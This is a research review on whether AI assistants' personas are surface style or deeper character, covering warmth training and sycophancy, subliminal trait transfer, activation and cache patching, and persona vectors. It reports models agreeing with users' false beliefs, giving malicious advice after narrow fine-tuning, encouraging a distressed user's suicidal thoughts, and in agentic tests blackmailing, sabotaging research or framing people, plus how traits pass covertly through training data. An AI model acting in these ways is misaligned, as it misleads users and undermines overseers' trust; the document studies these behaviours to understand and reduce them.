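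In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test that is missing for chat models. They trained small language models from scratch on the books of eight novelists, including Austen, Dickens and Twain, with one model per novelist. For every held-out book, the model trained on that book's author predicted the text best. They then repeated the training with every function word replaced by a placeholder, and again with every content word replaced. Content words alone reliably identified six of the eight authors and function words alone identified five, a difference too small to mean much. Each kind of word did worse alone than the full text.

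Word order seems to matter more for identifying novelists than for identifying chatbots. In *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), shuffling the words and masking the most common ones most reduced large models' ability to name literary authors. The number of words each mask removed mattered more than the kind of common word. The models may have recognised some famous passages from memory, which shuffling would prevent.

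The way an author uses "upon" can be enough to identify who wrote an essay, but it doesn't show whether that author was generous or cautious. Similarly, the way a chatbot uses "of" can identify the chatbot without showing what its character is like.

### Identity and character

Base models give the clearest evidence that a model's output is recognisable for reasons unrelated to a trained character. They have no single assistant persona, yet Sun's classifier still identified them 87.3% of the time. Their prompts and sampling settings differed from those behind the 97.1% result, so the gap between the two figures can't simply be attributed to post-training.

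Post-training can nevertheless replace much of a model's identity. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on replies from Llama and the other on replies from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

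Ko and colleagues found similar traces in six publicly available models trained on the output of GPT, Claude or Gemini. Their method identified the right teacher family for all six, correctly classifying between 63% and 94% of each model's texts. Two of the models trained on GPT's output had different base models, Qwen and Llama, and the method traced both to GPT.

These models could have copied phrases, layout, choice of content or all of these. Sun and colleagues didn't repeat the removal tests on their fine-tuned models, so we can't tell which. Doing so would be easy and useful, because the two Qwen copies differ only in the replies they were trained to imitate. If paraphrasing their replies into a neutral voice made the two copies indistinguishable, that would be good evidence that imitation mostly transfers style.

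In the part of the study closest to describing character, which didn't use the classifier, Sun and colleagues showed a judge model pairs of replies and asked how the two sources differed in tone, wording, openings, formatting and content. The judge described ChatGPT as detailed and descriptive, and Claude as concise and direct. When Claude was the judge, it also described Claude's replies as cautious and ready to acknowledge limitations. These traits are recognisable, but the prompts were mostly ordinary requests, and the questions covered presentation and content, not what either model would do when honesty conflicts with kindness.

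The eleven personas that Maiya and colleagues trained would be better for testing these removals than rival companies' chatbots, because each set of eleven starts from one model, so differences in pretraining can't help the classifier tell them apart. Removing rhymes and jokes might make the poetic and humorous personas unrecognisable, but the misaligned persona should still give bad advice in plain prose.

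### Adding a style after the reply

The reverse approach is to keep the content of a finished reply and add a style. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) did this in *PersonaFactory*, in a pilot on 604 conversations. They wrote descriptions of assistant styles, such as compact answers with no preamble or a gentle tone for stressful subjects, and matched one to each user. A model then either wrote a new reply in that style or restyled an existing one. Another model judged whether the style was recognisable and whether the content was the same as in a reference reply.

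| How the model produced the reply | Style recognisable | Same content as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Written again, no assistant style | 35.1% | 44.6% |
| Written in the matched style | 75.7% | 37.6% |
| Restyled afterwards | 67.1% | 96.9% |

The first row is the baseline for both columns. With no style to follow, a second attempt at the same reply had the same content only 44.6% of the time, because models vary what they include. Writing in a style lowered that agreement by only seven points. Restyling kept nearly all the content and still achieved about four fifths of the gain in recognisability (32 points out of 41). So a model can apply most of a style like these without changing the content.

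Two later comparisons by Doan and colleagues found a larger effect on content. In one, with 1,000 conversations, two ordinary replies to the same message agreed 59.6% of the time, while a styled reply agreed with the ordinary one 40.0% of the time. The styled replies were also much shorter, with a median of 313 words against 521, so they had to leave something out. In the other, which used existing conversations, agreement with the original reply fell from 42.4% without a style to 25.4% with one. There the styled replies were closer in length to the originals, but the unstyled ones were longer and so had more room to cover the same points.

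Restyling seemed to work somewhat less well in that last comparison. It made the style recognisable in 57.5% of replies, against 79.5% for replies written in the style from the start, and 93.0% of restyled replies kept their content. But on 35% of turns the restyling lost a quotation, number or other protected passage, so the researchers kept the original text. Those unchanged replies lower the recognition rate and raise the rate of preserved content. If all of them count as having the same content, about 89% of the replies that did change kept theirs.

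A single judge model made all these judgements. The style descriptions also required the model to keep every fact and requested detail, so any change of content happened despite the instructions. The styles cover presentation and include no values beyond a few safeguards, such as never agreeing with a false premise. A restyler that has to keep the content could make the advice to leave a secure job and open a bakery sound warmer or more formal, but it couldn't turn that advice into a suggestion to save for a year first.

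## What else changes when training targets only manner?

Doan and colleagues found that a model can restyle a finished reply while leaving nearly all of its content unchanged. Training a model on thousands of restyled replies is riskier, because it changes weights that the model also uses for facts and judgements. In the best-known experiment on this, a model trained to sound different gave more wrong answers. This suggests that manner is not a separate layer, although the result depended heavily on which manner the researchers chose.

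### Five models trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend, and told it to keep every fact and change only the style. The conversations were split equally among refusals, factual questions, creative writing, code, advice and other requests, so that models trained on them wouldn't link warmth to one kind of task. The researchers then trained five existing assistants to imitate the rewritten replies.

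They measured a reply's warmth with GPT-2, a small, old language model, by computing how much more probable the reply is after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models as they were after the second pass.

The original and warm versions answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some prompts added a remark about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model, or the stakes. Some added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." GPT-4o graded the replies.

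On average, the warm versions were wrong 7.43 percentage points more often. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Among single remarks, expressions of sadness widened the gap most, to 11.9 points, while expressions of admiration for the model narrowed it to about 5. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, so an increase of seven points is substantial.

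The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher). The main averages are the same as in the earlier version. The *Nature* version adds GPT-4o to two of the control experiments and describes the rewriting more cautiously, as something that "aims to" communicate the same content.

### Why the abstract gives a larger figure

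The abstracts of both versions report an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. The detailed results in the 2025 version suggest an explanation. They include each model's average accuracy across the four tasks under each of 18 conditions. Here are three of those conditions.

| Model | Points lost, plain question | Points lost, false belief | Points lost, false belief and sadness |
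|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Only about a third of the combinations of model and condition show a loss of 10 points or more, and nearly all of those involve Mistral Small or Qwen. The range in the abstract therefore seems to describe the bad cases, though losses on a single task could be larger than these averages. The press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) says "up to 30% less accurate", which adds to the confusion because a percentage isn't the same as percentage points. Qwen's worst fall, from 76.8% to 49.3%, is 27.5 points but 36% of its original accuracy. The average loss of 7.43 points is a better summary of what warmth training did, though the models differed a lot.

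### Did the rewriting change the content?

GPT-4o may have changed more than the style, because its instructions asked it to offer "sincere reassurance and encouragement", validate the user's feelings and give gentle comfort, especially when the information was difficult. Suppose someone asks whether a mole that has changed shape needs attention, and the original reply is "Yes, see a doctor this week." A warm rewrite might be "It's great that you're keeping an eye on this. It's probably nothing, but let's get it looked at this week." The rewrite keeps the advice but adds a claim that the mole is probably harmless. A model trained on many such replies could learn to reassure people whether or not there is good reason to. The researchers checked only 50 of the warm rewrites by hand.

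Their control experiment addresses part of this objection. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The 2025 version describes the cold replies as the warm ones with the warmth stripped out. If so, any fact lost in the warm rewriting should have been missing from the cold replies too, yet the cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points. The cause is therefore more likely to be something found only in the warm replies, such as reassurance, validation or a tone of intimacy.

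Some of those features arguably go beyond manner. Contractions and "we" add no information, but "you're right to feel that way" is a judgement about the user. The warm replies combined all of them, so the study can't show which ones made the model less accurate. Training a model on replies with contractions and "we" but no reassurance or validation would be a much stricter test of whether style alone affects accuracy.

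The researchers also gave the untrained models their warmth instructions in a system prompt. Qwen lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Llama 70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions and lost at most 3.7 in any condition. The Qwen result shows that the effect can occur without faulty training data. But the prompt also asked for reassurance and validation, so it has the same ambiguity.

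Reply length explains little of the gap. The warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, and errors rose by 0.32 points for every 100 characters fewer. The difference in length therefore accounts for less than half a point, and Ibrahim and colleagues still found a gap of 6.99 points after adjusting for it.

Most of the analysis also leaves out refusals. The original Llama 70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical questions and the warm version only 50. If the original tended to refuse questions it would have got wrong, leaving them out makes it look more accurate than it was. But the exclusion affects only about 4% of the medical questions for the two Llama models, and the largest losses were in Mistral Small and Qwen, which rarely refused medical questions in either version.

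### Where the errors come from

The warm models seemed to retain their knowledge. They scored about as well as the originals on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Multiple-choice questions leave hardly any room for warmth, so the errors may arise when the model writes a reply to a person. In *Open Character Training*, by contrast, the misaligned persona lowered accuracy even on tests where the model wrote nothing.

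In one reply published in the 2025 version, for example, the warm Mistral model was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney, who succeeded the man who resigned. After an opening like that, the model is likely to continue with something the user would agree with. The phrase is friendly, but like the polite "I can't", it also limits what the rest of the reply is likely to say.

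If such openings cause most of the errors, starting a warm model's reply with a neutral sentence should restore much of its accuracy. That would mean a few opening words had changed the substance of the answer. If the errors continued, it would mean that training on manner had made the model generally less willing to contradict people.

Ibrahim and colleagues expected accuracy to fall because people who want to seem warm often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone. Warm language and accommodating behaviour therefore tend to occur together in human writing, and a model trained to produce the language may also learn the behaviour. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which the rewritten replies directly taught the models to accommodate people. Under either explanation, asking for a change of style also changed the models' behaviour.

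### OpenAI's goblins

Ibrahim's team set out to change the models' manner everywhere. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a manner that OpenAI wanted only in certain replies but that also appeared in others. ChatGPT users could choose from several personalities. The system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", described a playful, enthusiastic mentor who loves science and undercuts pretension. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI gave extra reward to replies that suited this personality.

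Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors increasingly often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI eventually traced much of the habit to the Nerdy reward. In 76.2% of the datasets in its audit, this reward tended to score replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above replies to the same problem without either word. Each score covered the whole reply, so a model couldn't learn from it that the playfulness was intended and the goblins were incidental.

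Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so they averaged about 78 times as many goblins as other replies. The habit still spread beyond them. As training went on, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. Equal proportional rises can differ greatly in absolute size. For example, if Nerdy replies went from 100 goblins per thousand replies to 200, and other replies went from one to two, both rates would have doubled.

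OpenAI thinks that reusing its models' replies as training data made this worse. It found many replies that mentioned goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to mention goblins less.

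More than the word "goblin" evidently spread, because OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This looks like a habit of making whimsical comparisons, though the reward could have encouraged each creature separately. OpenAI tracked the creature words and not the wider personality, so we don't know whether the rest of the Nerdy character spread too. A nerdy mentor should also be eager to explain how scientists know something, or to correct a popular myth. If replies without the Nerdy prompt did more of that as goblin mentions increased, it would be evidence that a trait had spread. So far, the case shows only that a verbal habit can spread beyond the personality it came from.

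The goblin example also exposes a weakness in sorting tokens by type. "Goblin" is a noun, so a word count would class it as content rather than with stylistic words such as greetings, hedges and transitions. But its only purpose here is style, since a programmer who reads that there is "a little goblin" in the code learns no more than from the word "bug".

### Traits passed on through numbers

A model can also pick up a trait from text in which no reader could find it, which is called subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this by instructing a "teacher" model to love owls and having it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that hinted at the instruction, then trained a "student" model on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "owl" more often than it had before the training.

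In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average rate of owl answers rose from 1.1% to 30.7% and that of whale answers from 0.6% to 48.1%, although results varied widely between training runs. Llama 3.1 8B picked up the owl preference (17.8%) but almost no preference for the other four animals. The researchers also tried a teacher with malicious instructions. After training on its numbers, the Qwen student gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, up from 0%, while the Llama student stayed below 1%.

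Their explanation starts from the difference that the instruction makes to the probability of a number sequence. For a prompt p and a sequence r, they define the preference gap as

G(p, r) = log P(r | owl instruction, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p),

where the average is over several neutral instructions. A single sequence can have a positive or a negative gap. But over all the sequences that the teacher might write, the average gap equals the average KL divergence between the teacher with the owl instruction and the teacher with the neutral ones. KL divergence is never negative, so the teacher's numbers lean towards the owl instruction on average.

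Training the student on these sequences then moves it towards the state that the owl instruction would have put it in. After T training steps, its total movement in that direction is

δ = S + N,

where S is the accumulated push from the preference gaps and N is everything else, including noise. The student is certain to have moved towards the trait if S is larger than the size of N. The measurements fit this picture of slow accumulation. A sequence's gap barely predicted the effect of a single training step on that sequence, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. Over 200 steps, the average gap of a group of sequences predicted the student's movement well, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.85, though each of these came from only ten training runs.

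The trait hardly passes between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, students in one comparison named the owl 7% to 29% of the time, depending on the model. When they were different models, no student averaged more than about 2%, even though the researchers picked the sequences that looked most promising for each student. So the numbers have their effect because of how a particular model's internals respond to them, not because they spell out "owl" in a code that any model could read.

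### A small share of the tokens

Only a small part of the data seems to pass on the trait. Schrodi and colleagues compared teachers that had different favourite animals but wrote nearly identical numbers. They called the few places where the teachers' outputs differed "divergence tokens", and found that transfer largely stopped when they didn't train the student to predict these tokens.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested filters for subliminal learning on three models with up to 7 billion parameters, using three target animals for each. Divergence tokens made up about 10% of the data, and excluding them was the most effective filter for most combinations of model and animal. But finding these tokens requires other teacher models with different preferences, and a developer who doesn't know what trait to look for won't have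 those models.

The researchers therefore also tried methods that estimate each token's influence on the student directly. The best of these worked well for some animals and poorly for others. For a small Qwen model and a preference for dogs, training on only the highest-scoring 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on all of them. That 10% contained only about 20% of the divergence tokens, but most of the method's success seems to have come from those, so even within the small set of divergence tokens, some probably matter much more than others. For elephants, the scores separated influential tokens from the rest much less clearly.

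These results are another reason not to conclude from the base-rank comparisons that a change to a small share of tokens must be superficial. In the number experiments, the two versions of a teacher also differ at a small share of tokens. Those tokens are digits, which have little or no style, yet learning to predict them gives the student a preference about an unrelated subject that it later states in ordinary words.

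A favourite animal is a small part of a character, and the student states it in answer to a direct question. The malicious teacher's trait is closer to a persona, but it passed strongly only to Qwen and weakly to Gemma.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that when a model is trained on the right decisions, the explanation around a decision matters more than the decision itself. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where, as an autonomous agent, it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases.

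They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. Then they generated new transcripts with an extra instruction telling the assistant to think carefully about its role and oppose deception, and they deleted the instruction before training. The assistant also resisted in these transcripts, but it was more likely to explain why. The third set was quite unlike the tests: a user with an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the assistant had no action to take itself.

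| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas, good actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, good actions with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The reasons appeared in the visible reply, not in a hidden chain of thought. The deleted instruction could have improved the replies in other ways, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reasons. The advice data adds some support for their role. Claude rewrote each draft answer in that data to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without that step misbehaviour fell only to 19%. Giving advice about dilemmas evidently wasn't enough, and the quality of the answers made most of the difference.

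The model trained on the advice data also did better in other situations, with the best overall score on a broader automated audit for misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Anthropic had used such dilemmas in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

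A possible explanation is that many kinds of character would decline to blackmail someone. One might be obedient, another might suspect a test, and a third might care about the victim. A transcript that shows only the action fits all three, but one that includes reasons fits fewer, so it gives the model more information about which character to imitate. This agrees with Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects a character from those the model learned in pretraining. It would also help explain why models trained to use warm phrasing agreed with false beliefs, and why training on insecure code can make a model misbehave in general. On this account, a model learns something about the speaker from everything in an example, including what a developer considers mere style.

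Kutasov and colleagues did see signs that the models had only partly taken on the character. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a good deal about a character without consistently speaking as that character.

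Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This agrees with the weak results from training on good actions alone, and it suggests that training on reasons hasn't solved the problem.

Developers struggle to spread a good character, yet a habit of mentioning goblins spreads without any help. This is partly because people judge the two by different standards. A few mentions per thousand ordinary replies are enough to show that the habit has spread, even if it remains far more common in the personality it came from. A good character has to hold in nearly every situation, including ones that look nothing like the training data, so a few cases of blackmail per thousand would count as a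 failure.

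## Is the persona set inside the model before the reply begins?

Researchers can test whether a persona is already in place before the first greeting or hedge by copying internal activations from one version of a model into another. The results often support this for narrow habits added to a finished assistant. The evidence for an assistant's general character is less direct, and much of it comes from averages over whole replies, which can't show where in a reply the persona is.

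### What a model stores from the prompt

At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the KV cache. To process a new token, the model also computes a query, q, and compares it with the stored keys. In the standard design, token i receives the weight

a(i) = exp(q · k(i) / √d) / Σ exp(q · k(j) / √d),

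where k(i) is the token's key, d is the length of a key and the sum runs over every token j up to the new one. The layer then adds up the tokens' values in proportion to these weights. Apart from the choice of the words themselves, earlier tokens have no other way to influence later ones. If someone replaces the stored results for the prompt, the model writes its reply as though a different model had processed the question.

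### Exchanging caches between two versions of a model

Loos and Eberle did this with three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 12 narrow tasks, one at a time, using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small adjustment to them. The models were already assistants before this training, so the experiment concerns habits added to an assistant rather than the step from base model to assistant.

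To test whether the tuned model's cache is enough to produce a habit, they

1. ran the tuned model over the system prompt, the user's question and the chat-template tokens, and saved its cache;
2. put that cache into the original model in place of its own;
3. let the original model write the reply, choosing every word with its own weights.

The reverse test puts the original model's cache into the tuned model to see whether the tuned model needs its own. Loos and Eberle swapped the cache for the whole prompt, for the prompt without its last token, or for both the prompt and the reply. In the last case, the writing model chose each new word, then the other model processed it and supplied the stored results.

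| Kind of behaviour | What the models learned | Original model with the tuned cache | Tuned model with the original cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Replying in German, writing without capitals, refusing harmless requests, showing reasoning when told not to | Mostly shows the behaviour | Mostly loses it |
| Dispositions | Agreeing with false claims about geography, three kinds of misalignment | Shows much of it | Mostly loses it |
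| Capabilities | Extracting records, parsing sentences, turning Georgian or Hungarian spelling into sounds | Mostly doesn't gain it | Mostly keeps it |

The three kinds of misalignment are cases of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. The areas here were harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. The effect was small even in the tuned model. After the medical training, a judge model rated 7.2% of Qwen2.5's answers as clearly malicious, compared with none of the original model's. With the tuned model's cache for both prompt and reply, the original model gave such answers 4.8% of the time.

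Replying in German is a matter of style and agreeing with a false claim is a matter of substance, yet both behaviours mostly moved with the cache, so the distinction between style and substance doesn't explain which behaviours move. Habits and inclinations moved, while skills stayed behind. The superficial alignment hypothesis separates knowledge from format, and in this experiment dispositions moved as format did.

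A simpler explanation would be that the cache only affects the first word or two. Once the original model has written one German word, it will probably continue in German without the cache, just as supplying "I cannot" as the start of a reply leads to a refusal.

### The tokens where the change gathers

A second measurement partly answers this. Loos and Eberle had the cache's owner write the reply and made the other model process that same text, using the owner's cache for only the first k tokens. They scored the result as

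s(k) = D(original) / (D(original) + D(tuned)),

where each D is the average KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and those of the named model. A score of 0 means that the patched model predicts like the original and 1 that it predicts like the tuned model. If the divergences were 0.3 from the original and 0.1 from the tuned model, the score would be 0.75. All the models process the same words, so the words alone can't produce a high score. It is still an average over the reply, however, and the early words could account for much of it.

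For several of Qwen2.5's habits, including German replies and two kinds of misalignment, the score rose quickly inside the system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." It rose most steeply at "Qwen", at the comma after it, and at some chat-template tokens. The user's question hardly changed the score. The template tokens between the question and the reply raised it further, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for dispositions. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt, and nearly all of its shift came at the last template tokens.

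These tokens were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that training can store a behaviour at positions where the text never varies, and that the model then uses those positions as it replies. A comma in a system prompt is very unlike a characteristic phrase, because the model didn't write it and the user never sees it.

### How far the result extends

Stronger training weakened the pattern. When trained at the main learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the German-speaking Qwen2.5 stopped using German when it replied from the original model's cache. At ten times that rate it replied in German 64% of the time, and at twenty times, 86%. When Loos and Eberle trained all the weights at a fairly high rate, the tuned model used German 97% of the time with the original's cache, while the original model used German only 21% of the time with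 the tuned model's cache. In that case, the habit depended mostly on the weights used to produce words during the reply.

Misalignment also transferred less after full training. The fully trained models gave malicious answers 5 to 8% of the time, but the original model did so at most 1% of the time when given their caches for the prompt. Giving the trained models the original's cache cut their rate to 2% or less. So the behaviour seemed to need both the altered cache and the altered weights. A commercial assistant's persona may well be spread across both too, since a company's post-training changes a model far more than one short run on a narrow task.

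The capabilities result applies to ordinary training, not to what a cache can hold. Loos and Eberle cite other work in which researchers optimised a cache directly and matched the reasoning results of fine-tuning.

### Why some habits stay with one system prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which prompt tokens a model's habit depends on. They trained two small models on each of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts, which produced 120 trained models. The goblin habit spread widely to other prompts when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly stayed limited to the training prompt when it was learned under some more unusual ones.

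They could partly predict this before training. For each system prompt, they averaged the model's activations at the last token of the input over 10,000 web texts, then measured the distance from the average for the default prompt. The greater the distance, the less the trained behaviour spread. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The model had not written anything at that token, so the measurement can't reflect the tone of a reply, though it could reflect the wording of the system prompt.

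Zhao and colleagues then restored the untrained model's activations at one layer, either across the system prompt and the start of the user's turn or at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. When the goblin habit had not spread beyond one prompt, restoring activations across the system prompt and the start of the user's turn removed much of it. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, restoring them at the template tokens had that effect. The researchers infer that the template tokens, which appear in every conversation, may carry a default persona, while the system prompt may carry one that applies only under that prompt.

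The idea explains OpenAI's goblins well, but some of the evidence for it is less specific than it seems. If the default persona is special, training a model to reply under a playful prompt as it does under the default prompt should make habits it learns later spread further. They did, and sycophancy became almost as common under other prompts as under the playful one. But training the model to imitate a competitive or an amnesiac character under the playful prompt also made habits spread, though less. Habits that stay under one prompt can also be explained without a persona, since the system prompt could simply trigger the word "goblin".

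Manner and values again seem to influence the reply through the same pathway. Loos and Eberle describe an earlier experiment by the same team in which restoring the original cache for everything before the user's question made misaligned models behave properly again and made a model trained to be terse write long answers.

### From base model to assistant

For the larger change that turns a base model into an assistant, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B before and after it. They used a crosscoder, a small network that learns to rebuild both models' activations from one list of features. Leaving out constants,

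base activations ≈ Σ f(j) × b(j)

chat activations ≈ Σ f(j) × c(j),

where f(j) is how strongly feature j is active on a given text, and b(j) and c(j) are its directions in the two models. If b(j) has shrunk to almost nothing and c(j) hasn't, the feature is useful only for the chat model. The original version of the method produced many false cases, because it penalised long directions and could shrink one that the base model really used. The team changed the training rule, which removed most of them.

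Several of the chat-only features seem to represent parts of an assistant's character. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and weakly to "When are people scared?" Others responded to false statements by the user or to particular kinds of requests that the model refuses. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens.

To test how much the template tokens matter, the team built a hybrid of the base and chat models. At the middle layer, it used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's on all other tokens, then ran the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a reply, using the chat model's activations on template tokens closed roughly half of the gap between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's. The team left out figures for the first token because the hybrid would match the chat model almost perfectly there.

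A handful of markers accounts for half the gap, which is a large share, but some of it has a simple explanation. A base model has presumably seen few conversations with these markers, so its activations there are of little use to the chat model's upper layers. The hybrid also kept those upper layers, so it doesn't show that a base model could become an assistant through the markers alone. And a crosscoder can't show whether chat training created a feature or made an old one active in new places.

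Laubrock's study, described earlier, followed a change of this kind across layers and positions. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Simple classifiers could tell which from the models' internal states, almost perfectly for textbook summaries. But the models' own answers were often near chance or below it, and post-training made them worse on average.

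Two of the models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, had published checkpoints from each stage of training. In both, the answers to the textbook summaries got worse during the imitation stage. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers. Laubrock also swapped internal states between checkpoints, token by token, to find where those weights had their effect. From the middle of the network upwards, the change moved with the states of the question and answer cue, which come after the text, and not with those of the text itself.

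Post-training had therefore changed how the model used information before it answered. A small amount of data was enough to reverse such a judgement. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. The trained models became better at recognising AI-written newspaper and textbook passages, but fell below chance on short chat messages, where the cues that work for news are misleading.

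None of this tested a persona, but values could work similarly. Two assistants might both detect that a plan is risky, but that might change the advice of only one.

### What an average over a reply can show

Studies of persona directions mostly use activations from the reply. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers had three chat models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 replies for each. After a judge model had removed replies that were out of character, they computed

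v(role) = the average activation over all tokens of the role's replies

axis = v(default assistant) − the average of v(role) over all roles.

In all three models, the roles varied most along an axis from roles like the bard and the ghost to roles like the reviewer and the consultant. The default assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end. Pushing activations away from the assistant made the models more likely to claim another identity, and stronger pushes often made them write in a mystical, theatrical style.

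The axis is related to how the model behaves as well as how it sounds. In one long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant end of the axis and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range along the axis reduced the harm.

But an average doesn't show where in a reply the persona appears. If the persona runs through a whole 100-token reply, with every token scoring 1 along the axis, the average is 1. The average is also 1 if the persona is confined to the stylistic words, with ten greetings and hedges scoring 10 and the other 90 tokens scoring 0. Pushing the activations doesn't settle the question either, because the researchers pushed at every token. The result shows that the direction can change behaviour, but not where the model normally uses it.

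Activations from a reply also reflect the words already written. This is a bigger problem for the comparison with a base model. The researchers ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B over replies that the chat version had written in character, and found almost the same main directions in both models. The base model could evidently represent the differences between these characters, but those differences were already present in the text it was processing.

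In the same study, the directions that separate roles account for 19 to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary assistant replies. Roles also differ in vocabulary and sentence length, and any direction that tracks those will pick up variation from ordinary replies, so the figure isn't the share of the model's activity devoted to persona.

### Directions that predate the assistant

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (May 2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues asked how early such directions appear. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B and had each one continue descriptions of an evil or a harmless character named Alex. They used the difference between the average activations over the two sets of continuations as the direction for evil. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

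Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, which is about as early as the model could write coherently enough for the method to work. Directions from early checkpoints still made the post-trained assistant express the traits more when added to its activations, though humour developed late and weakly. At first the directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final form. That is low for two versions of the same direction, but unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0.

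So post-training didn't have to build these traits, but it did make some of them harder to bring out. Steering towards rudeness became weaker after imitation training, which uses polite examples, while steering towards evil and sycophancy became weaker only after preference learning. Politeness and harmlessness are both part of an assistant's persona, and here they seem to have come from different stages of training.

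A judge model scored the steered replies for each trait. One of the paper's examples of evil is advice to keep the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet, which is evil for what it recommends rather than for its tone. But many replies could presumably score high for evil just by sounding menacing.

### Trait words and full stops

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) addressed this worry in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They wrote 500 pairs of sentences for each of the Big Five personality traits. Both sentences in a pair described the same situation, but one gave a reaction typical of someone high in the trait and the other a reaction typical of someone low in it. They then looked for single features in an 8-billion-parameter model that were active on only one kind of reaction, and kept those that changed the model's replies when turned up or down.

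The agreeableness feature was often active on words such as "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", which fits the view that these features track tone. The conscientiousness feature was active mostly on full stops. By the time the model reaches a full stop, it has processed the whole sentence, so a feature active there can reflect the sentence's meaning, even though the full stop itself conveys no warmth or diligence.

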